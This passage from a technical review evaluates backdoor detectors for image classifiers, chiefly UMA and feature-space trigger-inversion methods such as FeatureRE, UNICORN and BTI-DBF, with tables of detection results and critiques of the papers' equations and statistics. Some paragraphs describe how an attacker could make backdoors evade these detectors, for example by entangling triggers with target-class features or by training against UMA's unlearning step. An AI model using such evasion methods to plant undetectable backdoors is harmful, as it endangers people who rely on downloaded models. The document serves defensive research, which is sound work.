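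| Network | Accuracy on the class, normal output | Accuracy on the class, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuned on random labels for the class | 0% | 92.5% |
| SalUn (changes only the weights most relevant to the class) | 0% | 92.6% |
| NegGrad+ (raises the loss on the class, keeps it low on others) | 0% | 67.1% |
| Trained from scratch without the class | 0% | 77.4% |

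Gao and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between the last layer and the features it receives. The features of the forgotten class still form a recognisable group, but the last layer no longer maps that group to the correct class. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) also finds that unlearning methods mainly change the last layer and leave the original features in place. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports that a forgotten CIFAR-10 class stayed about as compact and separate inside the network as before unlearning.

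A network trained without a class can still have features that separate that class from the others. For example, a network that distinguishes birds from trucks has probably learned features for wings and wheels, which also help identify an airplane. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, trained networks without some of the classes in CIFAR-100. A linear probe recognised those classes 75.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the network had only random weights. Probes did better when the original network was more accurate.

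None of these experiments used UMA's loss, though NegGrad+ is fairly similar to it. UMA also freezes the early layers and limits how far the copy can drift from the original, so it very likely leaves many airplane features in the network.

Leftover features are a less serious problem for UMA than they would be for privacy, because a feature that no longer leads to the output "airplane" can't help the search find a pattern that produces it. A pattern that closely imitates a real wing should produce the same internal features as a real airplane, which the copy no longer classifies as an airplane. But the forgetting term only covers ordinary photographs. An optimiser can try patterns that no photograph contains, and may find one that exaggerates or combines the leftover features and still produces "airplane".

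Another result from *BaDExpert* supports this worry. In networks trained only on clean images, Xie and colleagues found patterns that sent 99% of images to a chosen class. These patterns should depend heavily on what the networks had learned normally. After unlearning, the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy had fallen from 94.2% to 44.8%, but its pattern still worked on 95.3% of images. On traffic signs, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 41.0%, and the pattern still worked on 83.0%. The unlearning was not meant to remove any class completely, so UMA might do better. But a pattern that nobody planted can survive a lot of forgetting, and UMA would tend to mistake it for a trigger.

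### Searching the ablated network

For each class k, UMA searches the ablated copy for a trigger, using the mask and pattern that Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in Neural Cleanse. It minimises

ℓ(k, f′(A(x))) + λ·|m|

over clean images from the other classes. This is the Neural Cleanse loss, except that f′ is the ablated copy's prediction and the penalty weight is called λ. A(x) is the image with the pattern applied.

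Zhao and colleagues let the optimiser adjust an unrestricted number p for each pixel, and compute the mask value as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−p), which always lies between 0 and 1. Their paper gives the range 0 to 1 for p, but this can't be what they meant, because the mask value would then lie between 0.50 and 0.73 at every pixel and the mask could never shrink to a small patch.

A single fixed λ would suit some classes badly, especially since unlearning damages some features more than others. UMA therefore changes λ during the search, depending on how often the current pattern sends images to k:

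| Success rate of the current pattern | Change to λ in the paper's equation |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | Add a fixed step δ |
| Between 60% and 90% | No change |
| Below 60% | Subtract δ, or divide λ by 10 if subtracting would make it negative |

The text under this equation describes the opposite, lowering λ when the success rate is above 90% and raising it when the rate is below 60%.

The loss shows that the equation is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mask has a norm of 40 and a cross-entropy of 0.3, and another has a norm of 20 and a cross-entropy of 0.9. With λ = 0.01, their losses are 0.7 and 1.1, so the optimiser favours the larger mask. With λ = 0.05, their losses are 2.3 and 1.9, so it favours the smaller one. A higher λ therefore produces smaller masks. When a pattern works on more than 90% of images, there is room to shrink it, so λ should go up.

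Implementing the text instead would make the search unstable. A very successful pattern would lower λ, which would allow a larger mask and make the pattern even more successful. An unsuccessful pattern would raise λ and shrink the mask until nothing was left. The text also contradicts itself by describing the lower λ as a stronger limit on mask size.

UMA and Neural Cleanse both adjust the weight λ during the search, although Zhao and colleagues describe existing methods as using static weights. The real difference is the success rate UMA aims for, which is 60% to 90% instead of more than 99%. A lower target makes sense after ablation because unlearning may have damaged the backdoor. If its trigger now works on only 80% of images, a search that requires 99% might need a huge mask or fail entirely. The disadvantage is that patterns for clean classes also become easier to find, since they have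 to work on fewer images.

As with Neural Cleanse, the recovered pattern doesn't have to match the planted one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a search for alternative triggers that activate the same backdoor. In its tests on CIFAR-10, unlearning one of these alternative triggers left the attack success rate above 95% for patch, blended and warping attacks.

Alternative triggers could also help UMA when the planted trigger isn't a patch. For instance, a mask and pattern can't exactly reproduce a sepia filter, but another pattern may activate the same backdoor. That pattern's mask may stand out even if it is large, because ablation should make the masks for clean classes larger still. But like other methods that search for a single pattern, UMA may find nothing if the backdoor is source-specific or the trigger is input-specific.

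### Testing the pattern on a clean network

Leftover class features can still give a clean class a small mask. To remove these false alarms, UMA tries each recovered pattern on a second network without a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues reason that a universal adversarial perturbation exploits features that any network would learn from similar images, so it should often work on the second network too. A planted trigger should work only on the network the attacker trained.

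The second network has the same architecture as the suspicious one but starts from new weights, and the defender trains it on the clean test images. It only has to be roughly accurate, so Zhao and colleagues use a large learning rate and few passes through the data. This takes less than 5% of the original training time, and the defender can use the same network for every class. If a pattern makes this network classify at least 30% of images as class k, UMA treats the pattern as natural rather than as a backdoor.

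The fine-tuned copy that Lukas and Kerschbaum used for a similar comparison might keep part of the backdoor, in which case the planted trigger would work on both networks. UMA avoids this by starting from new weights, but the two networks may then learn quite different features, especially when one of them trains quickly on few images (the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000, compared with 50,000 for training). A perturbation that nobody planted may fail on the second network only because the features differ, and the false alarm then remains.

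The opposite error happens when the filter discards a correct detection because a real trigger transfers to a clean network. Zhao and colleagues note that the pattern recovered for a true target class may include some of the class's ordinary features, which also work on a clean network. This is most likely for triggers made of natural features, such as composite triggers.

The 30% limit also depends on the second network's accuracy. On a two-class task, a network that is 65% accurate assigns about 35% of the other class's images to k without any pattern, so the filter would discard almost everything. With ten classes, the errors are normally more spread out, but an inaccurate network may still confuse two similar classes often enough to affect the filter.

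UMA also needs more data for the filter than for the search. A defender might be able to invert a trigger with ten clean images per CIFAR-10 class, but could hardly train even a rough classifier on those 100 images.

### The anomaly index

Comparing mask sizes alone, as Neural Cleanse does, would be misleading here, because UMA's patterns may work on very different shares of images. Zhao and colleagues therefore give each class the value

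v = 100·s / |m|,

where s is the pattern's success rate. A small mask and a high success rate both increase v, so the suspicious class now has the highest value instead of the lowest. A pattern that works on 90% of images with a mask norm of 30 gets a value of 3.0, and so does one that works on 60% with a norm of 20.

The anomaly index is

|v − median| / ((MAD + median)/2),

where the median is taken over the values of all the classes, and MAD is their median absolute deviation, as in Neural Cleanse. UMA reports a backdoor if some class has an index above 2 and its pattern works on less than 30% of images on the clean network.

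Suppose a five-class network has the values 3.0, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9. The median is 1.0, and the distances from it are 2.0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the MAD is 0.2. The average of the MAD and the median is 0.6, so the class with the value 3.0 has an index of 2.0/0.6, or about 3.3. UMA flags that class, provided the pattern doesn't transfer.

Neural Cleanse would divide by 1.4826 × MAD, giving an index of 6.7 in this example. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why they include the median, but it helps when the classes are very similar. A clean network with the values 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05 has a MAD of 0.01. Dividing by the scaled MAD would give the last class an index of 2.7 and cause a false alarm, although its value is only 4% above the median. UMA gives the same class an index of 0.08.

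The rule also has a simpler form. An index above 2 means that v − median is greater than MAD + median, so UMA flags a class only if

v > 2 × median + MAD.

In the five-class example, the cutoff is 2.2. A class with an unusually low value can't have an index above 2, because v is never negative. The threshold of 2 is only a rule of thumb here, because the 95% probability that Zhao and colleagues mention from Neural Cleanse doesn't apply with UMA's divisor.

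UMA can't flag a two-class network at this threshold. If the two classes have values a and b, with b the larger, the median plus the MAD equals b, and both classes have an index of 1 − a/b, which is always below 1. This is slightly better than Neural Cleanse, whose index is 0.67 for every two-class network, because UMA's index rises when the two classes differ more. A defender would have to choose another threshold to use UMA on a two-class network.

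The index also depends on UMA ablating the classes about equally well, since each value comes from a different copy of the network. If unlearning damaged the backdoor in the five-class example and the search needed a mask twice as large, the value would fall from 3.0 to 1.5, well below the cutoff, and UMA would miss the backdoor. A clean class could also reach 2.3 if its copy kept more of that class's features than the other copies kept of theirs. UMA would then flag the clean class unless the transfer filter caught the pattern.

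UMA can also miss target classes when there are several, as Neural Cleanse did. *UMD* (2023) points out that most detectors assume a single target class. If three of the five classes were targets with a value of 3.0, the median would also be 3.0 and UMA would flag none of them. If only two were targets with that value and the other classes had values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, the cutoff would be 2.8 and UMA would still flag both.

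### Triggers that share the target's features

UMA works least well when the trigger is made of the target class's own features. In the last row of the earlier table, the trigger gets part of its effect from airplane features. Before ablation, the cat image with the trigger has an "airplane" score of 9, and the network classifies it as an airplane. After ablation, the score is 4, and the copy classifies the image as a cat. The search then needs a larger mask to activate what is left of the backdoor. Even if the search finds a mask that stands out, the pattern may contain enough airplane features to work on the clean network, and the transfer filter would discard it.

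*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* describes an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10, with "dog" as the target. The attacker took a small picture of a dog's face and blended a different random piece of it into each poisoned training image. As the pieces became less transparent, the similarity between the network's internal representations of triggered images and real dog images rose from 0.40 to 0.64, compared with about 0.67 among real dog images. With the least transparent pieces, it would be very hard to remove the dog class from the network without also removing most of the backdoor.

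Copying dog features into the trigger has drawbacks for the attacker. A strong trigger of this kind is visibly a piece of a dog, and Ex-Ray's tests showed that a large enough piece can fool a clean network. The faintest version, which copied the fewest dog features, still worked on 88% of images, but it leaves more for UMA to find.

An attacker who controls the training can also use a subtler method, choosing a trigger that looks nothing like a dog and training the network so that triggered images and real dogs produce similar internal features. Zhao and colleagues describe this entanglement as one of the main reasons recent backdoors are hard to detect. It could also defeat UMA, since removing the dog features would weaken the trigger. The TDC networks are a partial test of this, because the TDC organisers trained the backdoored networks to resemble clean ones.

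## What the tests of UMA showed

Zhao and colleagues tested UMA on 1,700 networks. A thousand came from the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC), whose organisers had trained the backdoored half to resemble clean networks. Zhao and colleagues trained the other 700 themselves. For each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, they trained 100 clean networks and 50 backdoored networks for each of five attacks.

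### Results on the TDC networks

UMA's TDC results almost certainly come from the competition's 1,000 training networks, the only ones with public labels according to Huster and colleagues. The training set has 125 clean and 125 backdoored networks per dataset, which fits the error rates that Zhao and colleagues report for the TDC, all of which are multiples of 0.8%, or one network in 125.

Testing on a competition's training set is fair for a detector that learns nothing from labelled networks, as long as nobody used the labels to choose its settings. UMA has several such settings, including the share of frozen layers and the 30% limit in the transfer filter. Zhao and colleagues don't describe a separate set of networks for choosing them, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

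These are the AUC-ROC scores in percent, so 50 is chance:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | 85.8 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.1 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| MNTD | – | – | – | – | 62.5 |
| ABS with Ex-Ray | 55.1 | 52.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| K-Arm | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With 125 networks of each kind, an AUC near 91 has a standard error of about 2 points, and the average over four datasets has one of about 1 point. UMA's lead of 19 points over Neural Cleanse is far too large to be luck. UMA also made fewer errors of both kinds on every dataset:

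| Dataset | Clean models flagged: UMA | Clean models flagged: Neural Cleanse | Backdoored models missed: UMA | Backdoored models missed: Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.0% | 17.6% | 21.6% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 26.4% | 11.2% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.8% | 20.8% | 7.2% | 37.6% |
| GTSRB | 12.8% | 46.4% | 9.6% | 19.2% |

Altogether, UMA flagged 72 of the 500 clean networks and missed 62 of the 500 backdoored ones, for an accuracy of 86.6%. Zhao and colleagues don't report patch and blended triggers separately, so it isn't clear whether the 62 misses mostly involve one type of trigger.

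### How good the baselines were

Zhao and colleagues compare UMA's score of 91 with an average of 59.1 for the four baselines. That average isn't very meaningful, because two of the baselines flagged almost nothing and the figure for a third comes from another source. Only the Neural Cleanse result looks like a proper test of the method. Mazeika and colleagues got 73.7 with their own version of Neural Cleanse on the hidden TDC test networks, close to the 71.8 in this comparison.

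K-Arm flagged none of the 1,000 networks. Its AUC of exactly 50 on all four datasets is odd, because even a useless detector would normally score a few points above or below 50 on a sample of 250 networks. Either K-Arm gave every network the same score, or Zhao and colleagues computed its AUC from the yes-or-no verdicts. Either way, the figure doesn't show how well K-Arm's mask sizes could rank these networks.

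Other results suggest that K-Arm can do better. It had an AUC of about 90 on TrojAI's hidden networks when Shen and colleagues submitted it. In the TDC track on naming the target class, one team combined K-Arm with PixelBackdoor, another trigger-inversion method, and named the right class for 96.2% of the test networks. That team's task was easier because it knew that every network had a backdoor and had 500 labelled examples for tuning its method. Still, K-Arm's zero detections out of 500 seem more likely to result from unsuitable settings than from a limit of the method. For example, its pre-screening may have rejected every class before the search began.

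ABS with Ex-Ray flagged 16 backdoored and 15 clean MNIST networks, and nothing on the other datasets. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the TDC backdoors are spread over many neurons, so that no small group of neurons behaves unusually. This is plausible, since ABS relies on raising one neuron's activation at a time, but the implementation may also matter. In *Primary Round Concluded*, a post on the competition's forum, the TDC co-organiser mmazeika (2022) explained that the PyTorch version of ABS works only for certain architectures and that the organisers had to adapt it to the TDC networks. Without Ex-Ray, their version had an AUC of 62.9 on the hidden test set, about 10 points higher than ABS with Ex-Ray had here but still far below UMA.

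Zhao and colleagues didn't run MNTD, because it needs a large number of shadow models. They took MNTD's score of 62.5 from the competition's leaderboard. In the forum thread *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*, ildefons (2022) asked why the published code scored lower than the leaderboard, and was told that the leaderboard version had trained on all the labelled networks instead of 80% of them. Zhao and colleagues almost certainly tested UMA on those labelled networks, so MNTD's score must come from different ones. This probably makes little difference to the score, since Mazeika and colleagues report 63.4 for MNTD on the final test set.

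So the TDC results are good evidence that UMA beats Neural Cleanse on these networks. They are much weaker evidence about K-Arm and Ex-Ray.

### UMA's 91 and the winner's 99.98

UMA's AUC of 91 is well below the TDC winner's 99.98, but the winning team had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from. Its result measures how well a defender can recognise an attacker's work after studying 500 examples of it. UMA's result applies to a defender who has one network, some clean images and no other networks to learn from. Someone who has downloaded a single classifier from a public repository is in that position, so the 99.98 is mostly irrelevant to them.

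Huster and colleagues' linear classifier of weights offers a closer comparison, because they trained and tested it on different parts of the same 1,000 networks. UMA does well for a detector that uses no labels. Its AUC is 8 points lower than the classifier's on CIFAR-10 and 5 points lower on CIFAR-100, and the differences on the other two datasets are within sampling error.

Detectors that work without labelled networks may not have to lose even that much accuracy. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that judges a single network from its outputs alone. It starts with a random trigger of a chosen type, such as a patch or a filter, and changes it a little at a time. It keeps changes that raise a smoothed version of the attack success rate, and sometimes accepts a worse trigger so that the search doesn't get stuck. Popovic and colleagues report almost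 perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets. However, the defender has to choose which types of trigger to search for, whereas UMA uses the same mask and pattern for every type.

### Five other attacks

For the 700 networks they trained themselves, Zhao and colleagues used the official code for each attack, and every backdoor worked on more than 98% of images. The patch was a rectangle covering about 14% of the image, which they chose because Neural Cleanse gives such networks an anomaly index below 2. All figures are percentages:

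| Trigger | CIFAR-10: AUC | Clean flagged | Backdoored missed | GTSRB: AUC | Clean flagged | Backdoored missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 91.7 | 8 | 16 | 99.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Composite | 83.2 | 6 | 28 | 94.8 | 4 | 10 |
| Reflection | 89.0 | 6 | 26 | 95.0 | 2 | 8 |
| Colour filter | 97.0 | 6 | 0 | 98.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Frequency-domain | 95.0 | 6 | 4 | 98.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 91.2 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 97.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

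(Zhao and colleagues give 3.2% as the average false positive rate on GTSRB, but their five figures average 2.8%.)

Each test used 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks, so an AUC of 90 has a standard error of about 3 points. The gap between the large patch and the reflection on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between composite and filter triggers is probably real. The five tests also share clean networks, because Zhao and colleagues drew 50 from the same pool of 100 each time, so the average false positive rates are less precise than they would be with 250 separate clean networks.

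Composite triggers were the hardest to detect on both datasets, as expected, since they are made from ordinary features. UMA still did well on several triggers that a small mask can't reproduce. Many detectors are never tested on such triggers, and Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations of defences rely on simple, visible patches.

The false positive rates are much lower here than on the TDC networks, at 6.4% against 20% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% against 12.8% on GTSRB. Since these are all clean networks trained on the same images, the difference must come from the architecture, the training or UMA's settings. A defender can't know which rate will apply to a network someone else trained. The TDC figures are probably the better guide, because Zhao and colleagues had no control over the training of those networks.

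The tests of UMA on the 700 networks didn't include any of the published scanners. The UMA paper cites earlier reports that defences such as Neural Cleanse and ABS do badly against these attacks, but it leaves out Ex-Ray, which was built partly to detect composite and reflection triggers. In tests by Ex-Ray's designers, ABS with Ex-Ray was about as accurate on these two triggers as UMA was on CIFAR-10 (83% and 84%). UMA's accuracy was higher on GTSRB, at 93% and 95%. Because the two detectors were tested on different networks, these results don't show that either is better against these attacks.

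### What ablation and the transfer filter contribute

To find out which parts of UMA matter, Zhao and colleagues removed the transfer filter, which tries each recovered pattern on a second, clean network. Then they removed the ablation as well, so that the search ran on the original network. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Full UMA | Without the transfer filter | Without the filter or ablation |
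|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 91.7 | 88.8 | 68.8 |
| Composite | 83.2 | 89.0 | 50.3 |
| Reflection | 89.0 | 86.1 | 59.4 |
| Colour filter | 97.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| Frequency-domain | 95.0 | 90.0 | 53.6 |
| Average | 91.2 | 89.6 | 65.6 |

The transfer filter mainly reduces false alarms. Without it, the false positive rate rises from 6.4% to 24%, although the average AUC hardly changes. On GTSRB, the filter removed most of the false alarms without losing any correct detections. On CIFAR-10, it also rejected real triggers, probably because the recovered patterns contained some of the target class's ordinary features. For composite backdoors, it prevented false alarms on 10 of the 50 clean networks but lost 12 correct detections, so UMA was slightly more accurate without it.

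(They don't explain how a yes-or-no filter affects an AUC that they compute from the anomaly index. Presumably UMA ignores the classes that the filter rejects and uses the highest index among the rest.)

Ablation reduces the share of backdoored networks that UMA misses from 45.2% to 7.6%. The false positive rate is 24% with or without ablation, even though ablation is meant to stop class features from passing for triggers, which might be expected to reduce false alarms.

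The anomaly index probably explains this. UMA flags a class whose value is more than about twice the median, and ablation makes patterns harder to find for all the clean classes. In a clean network, every value falls, but a class that was twice as easy to reach as the others may still be twice as easy. In a backdoored network, the target class keeps its planted shortcut while the other classes' values fall, so the target stands out more.

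Colour filters are an exception, because the search detected 49 of the 50 backdoored networks without ablation, with an AUC of 96. UMA's success on this attack is therefore not evidence that ablation helps. Perhaps these networks also respond to some compact pattern that the search finds easily. For the other four attacks, ablation raises the average AUC from 58.0 to 88.5.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version with the transfer filter but without the ablation. Their results imply that it would still miss at least 45.2% of the backdoored networks, because the filter can only withdraw detections. Even if the filter removed every false alarm, accuracy would be at most 77.4%, compared with 89.4% for the full method.

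The size of ablation's effect is still somewhat uncertain, because the version without ablation kept UMA's other settings. These included the target success rate of 60% to 90%, which suits networks that unlearning has damaged. A search tuned for intact networks might have done better than 65.6. Running the original Neural Cleanse on the same 700 networks would have settled this.

### Whether more classes help

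For all five attacks, UMA did better on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that ablation does less damage when there are many classes. They write that the TDC results show the same pattern, but this holds only for UMA's accuracy, which was higher on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 (88.8% against 84.4%). Its AUC was slightly lower on GTSRB (91.7 against 92.0).

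Comparing datasets is also a poor way to isolate the effect of the number of classes, because the images and architectures differ too. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, yet UMA's AUC differs by 6 points between them. The best available comparison is between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have similar images and, in the TDC, the same type of network. UMA's AUC is 2.6 points higher with 100 classes, which is about one standard error of the difference. Neural Cleanse's AUC is 4.7 points lower with 100 classes, so the explanation could be right, but these tests don't establish it.

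Another possible explanation is that the anomaly index compares each class with the median, which is more stable over 43 classes than over ten. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues would have needed to repeat the test without ablation on GTSRB, but they did so only on CIFAR-10.

### Run time

On one CIFAR-10 network and the same hardware, UMA took 195 seconds, ABS took 333 and Neural Cleanse took 800. Neural Cleanse still took 395 seconds after Zhao and colleagues raised its learning rate and halved the number of passes through the data. UMA needs at most two passes to unlearn the class and about a tenth of a pass to search for the trigger, so unlearning probably takes most of its time. It isn't clear whether the 195 seconds include training the second network for the transfer filter.

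UMA's speed advantage over ABS probably disappears on networks with more classes. UMA has to unlearn and search each class separately, which took about 20 seconds per class here. If that stayed constant, a network of the same size with 43 classes would take about 14 minutes, and one with 100 classes would take over half an hour. ABS's run time depends on the size of the network, so ABS would become faster than UMA at around 17 classes. This is a rough estimate from a single measurement, but most defence papers don't report run times at all. Abad and colleagues found them in only about 5% of the papers they reviewed.

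### Attackers who know the method, and independent tests

Zhao and colleagues didn't test UMA against an attacker who knows how it works. The developers of about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed at least considered such an attacker. Testing on the TDC networks isn't a substitute, because the organisers made those networks hard to detect in general, before UMA existed, and did nothing to counter unlearning.

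An attacker who controls the training could run UMA's unlearning step while planting the backdoor, and adjust the weights until forgetting the target class also disables the trigger. The attacker could instead choose a trigger that works moderately well on clean networks, so that the transfer filter discards it. This second approach might succeed, because the filter already made UMA miss 12 composite backdoors on CIFAR-10 that nobody had designed to exploit it.

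Nobody appears to have published an independent test of UMA since Zhao and colleagues presented it in March 2024, although their code is public. Abad and colleagues re-ran several defences in 2025, including Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, but not UMA. With default settings, most of the defences they measured by attack success rate gave very different results from one dataset to another. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate after the defence varied widely for more than half of the methods. Zhao and colleagues give a single figure for each test of UMA and report no repeated runs, so it is unknown how much UMA's results vary between runs.

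Abad and colleagues also tested the three detectors on Narcissus, a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Where the attack planted a backdoor, it evaded all three. UMA's tests don't include Narcissus or any source-specific backdoor. They also use only small images and at most 100 classes, so it isn't known how UMA would perform on a network trained on ImageNet.

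## Trigger inversion in feature space

Neural Cleanse and UMA both search for a mask and a pattern in the image, but some triggers don't have that form. A warping trigger changes each pixel according to the nearby image content, and a sepia filter changes it according to its original colour. No single pattern can reproduce these triggers or input-specific ones, and a mask that imitates one may have to cover most of the image.

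A backdoored network assigns all triggered images to one class, so at some point before the output it must process them similarly. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), looked for this similarity in CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including warping, filter and input-specific ones. They selected the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to each backdoor. Most triggered images produced similar values on those neurons whatever the picture showed, while clean images did not. Even a trigger that covers the whole image can therefore produce a consistent pattern in a small set of neurons, and a detector can search for that pattern.

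### FeatureRE

Wang and colleagues built the detector FeatureRE on this observation. It splits the network after the last convolutional layer into A, which turns an image into features, and B, which turns features into class scores. For each class k, it searches for a mask m and a pattern u over the features that minimise

ℓ(k, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·u)).

This is the Neural Cleanse loss with features in place of pixels. On its own it would be far too easy to satisfy, because an optimiser could choose feature values that no picture ever produces. FeatureRE therefore also trains a second network, F, that alters images, and sets u to the average features of the altered images under the mask. The search has three limits:

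- The altered image F(x) must stay close to x.
- The features under the mask must vary little from one altered image to the next.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

FeatureRE distinguishes a trigger from an adversarial perturbation mainly by the second limit. A perturbation can push different images into class k by changing their features in different ways, while a trigger should set the same few features to nearly the same values every time. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the pattern sends more than 80% of clean images to k, without comparing the classes with each other.

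These limits don't rule out the ordinary features of a class. The features that normally indicate an airplane might fit within the 5%, and then only the limit on F stops the search from drawing a faint airplane on every picture. When Wang and colleagues loosened that limit from 0.15 to 0.35, the number of clean networks falsely flagged rose from one to three out of 20.

In the main tests, FeatureRE used ten clean images per class to examine 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for each attack. It detected all 20 patch backdoors, 18 each of the filter and warping backdoors, and 19 input-specific ones. It also flagged one clean network per attack, probably the same one each time, since every detector had the same number of false alarms across the four attacks. K-Arm also detected all 20 patch backdoors, but only nine of the warping backdoors, two of the input-specific ones and none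 of the filter backdoors.

An attacker can counter this defense by training the network so that the trigger's features no longer work independently of the rest of the image. This reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy to 65%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

### UNICORN

FeatureRE's constraints mostly concern what a trigger does inside the network. *UNICORN* adds a description of the trigger itself. It defines a triggered image as

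φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·v),

where φ converts the image into some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. For a patch, φ does nothing and the formula is the usual one. A frequency-domain trigger that fixes a few waves of brightness changes every pixel, but if φ is the Fourier transform, it overwrites only a few numbers. The mask is small again, just not in the pixels.

The defender doesn't know which φ the attacker used, so UNICORN learns one. It trains one network for φ and another for its inverse, along with m and v, separately for each possible target class. Such flexible networks could learn almost any change to an image, so the search has four constraints:

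- Converting an image and converting it back must return nearly the same image. Otherwise the conversion could act as a trigger with no help from the mask.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The triggered image must look similar to the original, scoring above 0.85 on an index where 1 means identical.
- A small share of the network's internal features, 10% by default, must be enough to produce the target class. UNICORN takes those features from a triggered image and all the others from a different clean image, and the network must still output the target.

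The last constraint is meant to exclude adversarial perturbations, which may work only with the features of the image they were made for. Without it, the average success rate of the recovered triggers on one architecture fell from 94% to 65%. This is slightly odd, because removing a constraint can't lower the best success rate the search can reach. *UNICORN* measures success on images that the search didn't use, so perhaps the unconstrained triggers overfitted the ten images per class that it did use.

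UNICORN's recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average, across eight attacks, eight architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the poisoning rate as 5%. For a warping trigger on one CIFAR-10 network, UNICORN's recovered trigger worked on 99.95% of images and Neural Cleanse's on 62%. These figures show that UNICORN can activate many kinds of backdoor. They are weak evidence about detection, because every network in those tests had a backdoor, and a flexible search may also find a working trigger in a clean network.

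### BTI-DBF

Both detectors try to find the backdoor's features directly, although the defender has no triggered images. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, a method that uses clean images to find the features the network needs for its normal predictions and treats the rest as suspicious.

The first step learns a mask m over the features by minimising

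Σ [ℓ(y, B(m·A(x))) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·A(x)))],

where y is the correct label. BAN's mask loss is the same except for an added penalty on the mask's size. The second step trains a network G that alters images, by minimising

Σ [‖m·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖],

while keeping G(x) close to x. So G must leave the clean features alone and change the others as much as it can. An ordinary adversarial perturbation probably works partly by disturbing the clean features, which the first term penalises.

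Neither loss uses a target class, so BTI-DBF needs only one search however many classes there are. The defender then runs the altered images through the network and takes the most commonly predicted class as the suspected target. BTI-DBF took about a minute on CIFAR-10, and UNICORN took more than 20 times as long.

Xu and colleagues trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 networks per attack, each with a different target, and ran every method five times on each. The table shows how often each method named the right target, where guessing would give 10%:

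| Trigger | BTI-DBF | UNICORN | FeatureRE | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Warping | 100% | 86% | 18% | 16% |
| Input-specific | 100% | 18% | 22% | 18% |
| Fewer colour levels | 98% | 34% | 16% | 16% |

Without the mask, when G could change all the features, BTI-DBF identified the right target only 22% to 68% of the time on these attacks. The mask clearly helps, but this test also included no clean networks, so it gives no false positive rate.

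### A mask that keeps everything

Separate experiments with BAN exposed a flaw in BTI-DBF's first step. Xu and colleagues, who designed BAN, point out that nothing in the loss keeps the mask small. If m is 1 everywhere, the first term is as low as it is for the full network. The second term is then computed with all features set to zero, so the network does about as badly as guessing. This mask is already close to a good solution, but it leaves no features outside the mask for G to change.

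This happened with a patch trigger, where the mask summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The original BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 networks with patch triggers, none of 20 with blended triggers and 7 of 20 with warping triggers. With a penalty on the size of the mask, it flagged 18, 20 and 18 respectively. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the perfect scores in the table above, even though identifying the target class is a different task from deciding whether a network has one. Differences in training or implementation may explain part of the gap.

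The same experiments provide a rare comparison of these detectors on common networks, including clean ones. All of the networks used CIFAR-10, and the results below add up three architectures:

| Detector | Patch and blended, caught of 120 | Warping, input-specific and colour-level, caught of 180 | Clean, flagged of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 115 | 43 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 94 | 117 | 10 |
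| UNICORN | 104 | 139 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with the penalty | 108 | 152 | 9 |

Moving the search into feature space helps detect the triggers it was designed for, but all three newer detectors caught fewer of the simple backdoors than Neural Cleanse did. UNICORN also flagged a third of the clean networks, probably because its freedom to learn a transformation lets it find a working "trigger" in networks that have none. FeatureRE and UNICORN missed all 20 networks with a source-specific backdoor, while the repaired BTI-DBF caught all of them.

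BAN did better than any of these, but its designers chose the settings and ran the comparison, so the baselines may not have performed as well as they could. FeatureRE's results vary a lot between papers. For warping triggers on CIFAR-10, it detected 90% of backdoored networks in its own tests and 78% in the BAN comparison, and it identified the right target only 18% of the time in the BTI-DBF tests.

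### Masking compared with unlearning

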